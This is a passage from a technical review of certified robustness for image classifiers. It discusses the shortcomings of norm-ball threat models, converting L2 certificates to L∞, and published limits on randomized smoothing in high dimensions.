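An L0 version of the attack changed the labels people gave to 55 of 100 digits, with a median of 25 altered pixels. Box-NN's median certificate on MNIST is well below this, at 13 pixels, but some digits probably need fewer changes than others. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already advised researchers to choose certified distances carefully for this reason.

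Smaller radii reduce the problem but may not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more likely to miss changes in an image's true label, even with L∞ limits below 0.1. Shifting and rotating the training images helped, but the networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

On ImageNet, the same researchers replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible, so no L2 radius could include the noise and exclude the pineapple. A change of 19 is far larger than the radii of up to 3 in the smoothing results above, but covering a small object in a photograph would take a smaller change.

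A better measure of distance would place every image closer to images with the same correct label than to images with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Why researchers still measure distance this way

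A norm ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance of a given input, describes many real changes poorly. For instance, adding 0.01 to every value in a 224-by-224 colour image hardly alters how it looks. But the image has 150,528 values, so the L2 distance is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, more than any radius in the ImageNet results above. Ghiasi and colleagues also list rotations, colour shifts and images produced by generative models as attacks that norm balls don't describe well.

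The usual defence of norm balls is practical. Under the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a classifier answer wrongly, so checking one requires a person to judge the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues explain that researchers limit the size of the change to make the problem tractable, and assume that small changes don't alter the right answer. This justifies using small norm balls as a minimum test, since a classifier that fails on an imperceptible change clearly has a fault, but it doesn't justify treating a pass as proof of security against an attacker who can rotate the image or change the lighting.

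Researchers have also certified other kinds of change, such as the patches discussed earlier. Voráček and Hein mention certificates based on measures of visual similarity and on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across an image.

### Converting an L2 radius to L∞

If each of an input's d values changes by t, the L2 distance is t√d. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of R/√d. For the ImageNet image, √d is about 388, so an L2 radius of 0.5 gives an L∞ radius of about 0.0013. On the 0 to 255 brightness scale this is 0.33, so the certificate doesn't cover a change of even one level in every value.

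The table shows the L2 radius needed to cover larger L∞ changes.

| Change allowed to every value | L2 radius needed on CIFAR-10 | L2 radius needed on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level out of 255 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 2 levels | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| 8 levels | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| 16 levels | 3.5 | 24.3 |

The conversion works fairly well for small images. Chen and colleagues certified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.5, which covers L∞ changes of 2.3 levels. The best ReLU network in the earlier comparison, trained for L∞ changes, certified 66.0% at 2 levels, although its certificates were deterministic. On ImageNet, the conversion falls far short of common L∞ limits of 8 or 16 levels. Even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of at most 3.8σ, so covering 8 levels would require σ = 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white.

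### How far other kinds of noise could help

Three papers from 2020 show that there is a limit to how much another noise distribution could increase the L∞ radii over those from Gaussian noise, which suits the L2 distance. The papers cover all Lp distances, which raise the size of each change to the power p, add the results, and take the pth root. L2 is the case p = 2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. For p ≥ 2, Gaussian smoothing certifies an Lp radius of R/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where R is the L2 radius and d is the number of input dimensions.

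Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for every value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top label has a share pA of at least one half and the runner-up has pB, the certified radius can't exceed

σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

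The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d input values and compares the total with a threshold. Changing each value by t moves the total by dt, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker can therefore overcome the noise with a t of roughly σ/√d.

For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the upper limit on the certified L∞ radius is 2.24σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ/√d, so changing the noise could enlarge the radius by at most 75% in this case. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the upper limit is only 0.73 brightness levels.

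In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved a limit that applies to any noise distribution whose guarantee holds for every base classifier. For a fixed L∞ radius and a fixed lead in the vote, the standard deviation of the noise must grow at least in proportion to √d for 99% of the pixels. Because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the image. They conclude that dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by √d gives almost the largest L∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

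That result limits the noise but doesn't directly limit the smoothed classifier's accuracy. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) addressed accuracy more directly and let the noise distribution vary from input to input. They assumed two classes, a certificate that uses only the label probabilities, and that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier can distinguish their noisy copies to a fixed degree. If the certificate has to cover votes only slightly above one half, the radius must shrink at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for Lp norms with p above 2. For L1 and L2, it can't grow with d.

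The accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is more demanding for photographs than it sounds. Two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are 1 apart in L∞ distance. The condition requires that difference to stay detectable under the noise, although a photograph's label rarely depends on one pixel. Cohen and colleagues show, by averaging neighbouring pixels, that the certified change per pixel can stay the same as d grows. So the limits don't prove that L∞ radii must shrink whenever an image gains resolution, but they rule out a large improvement from changing the noise alone.

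*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that L2 radii also shrink as the dimension d grows, citing an upper limit on these radii that Wu and colleagues proved in 2021. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise, so it shrinks only if that radius grows more slowly than √d. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius is roughly σ√d, so the limit stays near 5σ however large d is.

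If σ varies from image to image, it can change only very slowly between neighbouring inputs, according to *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021). This is because even slightly different noise levels are easy to tell apart in high dimensions. On ImageNet, the typical length of the noise is 194 at σ = 0.50 and 198 at σ = 0.51, while the length varies by only about 0.4 from sample to sample. The two noise distributions hardly overlap, so a base classifier could treat them completely differently.

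All three limits apply to smoothing, not to bound propagation or Lipschitz networks. Smoothing can also avoid Yang and colleagues' limit by using more information about the base classifier. An earlier method they cite measures many of the classifier's statistical properties, but it takes about 100 times as long as methods that use only the label probability. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists double sampling, which adds a second noise distribution, and methods that reduce the input's dimension. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* notes that the smoothed classifier's derivatives at a single input could in theory reveal the whole function, but that even the first derivatives take a very large amount of computation.
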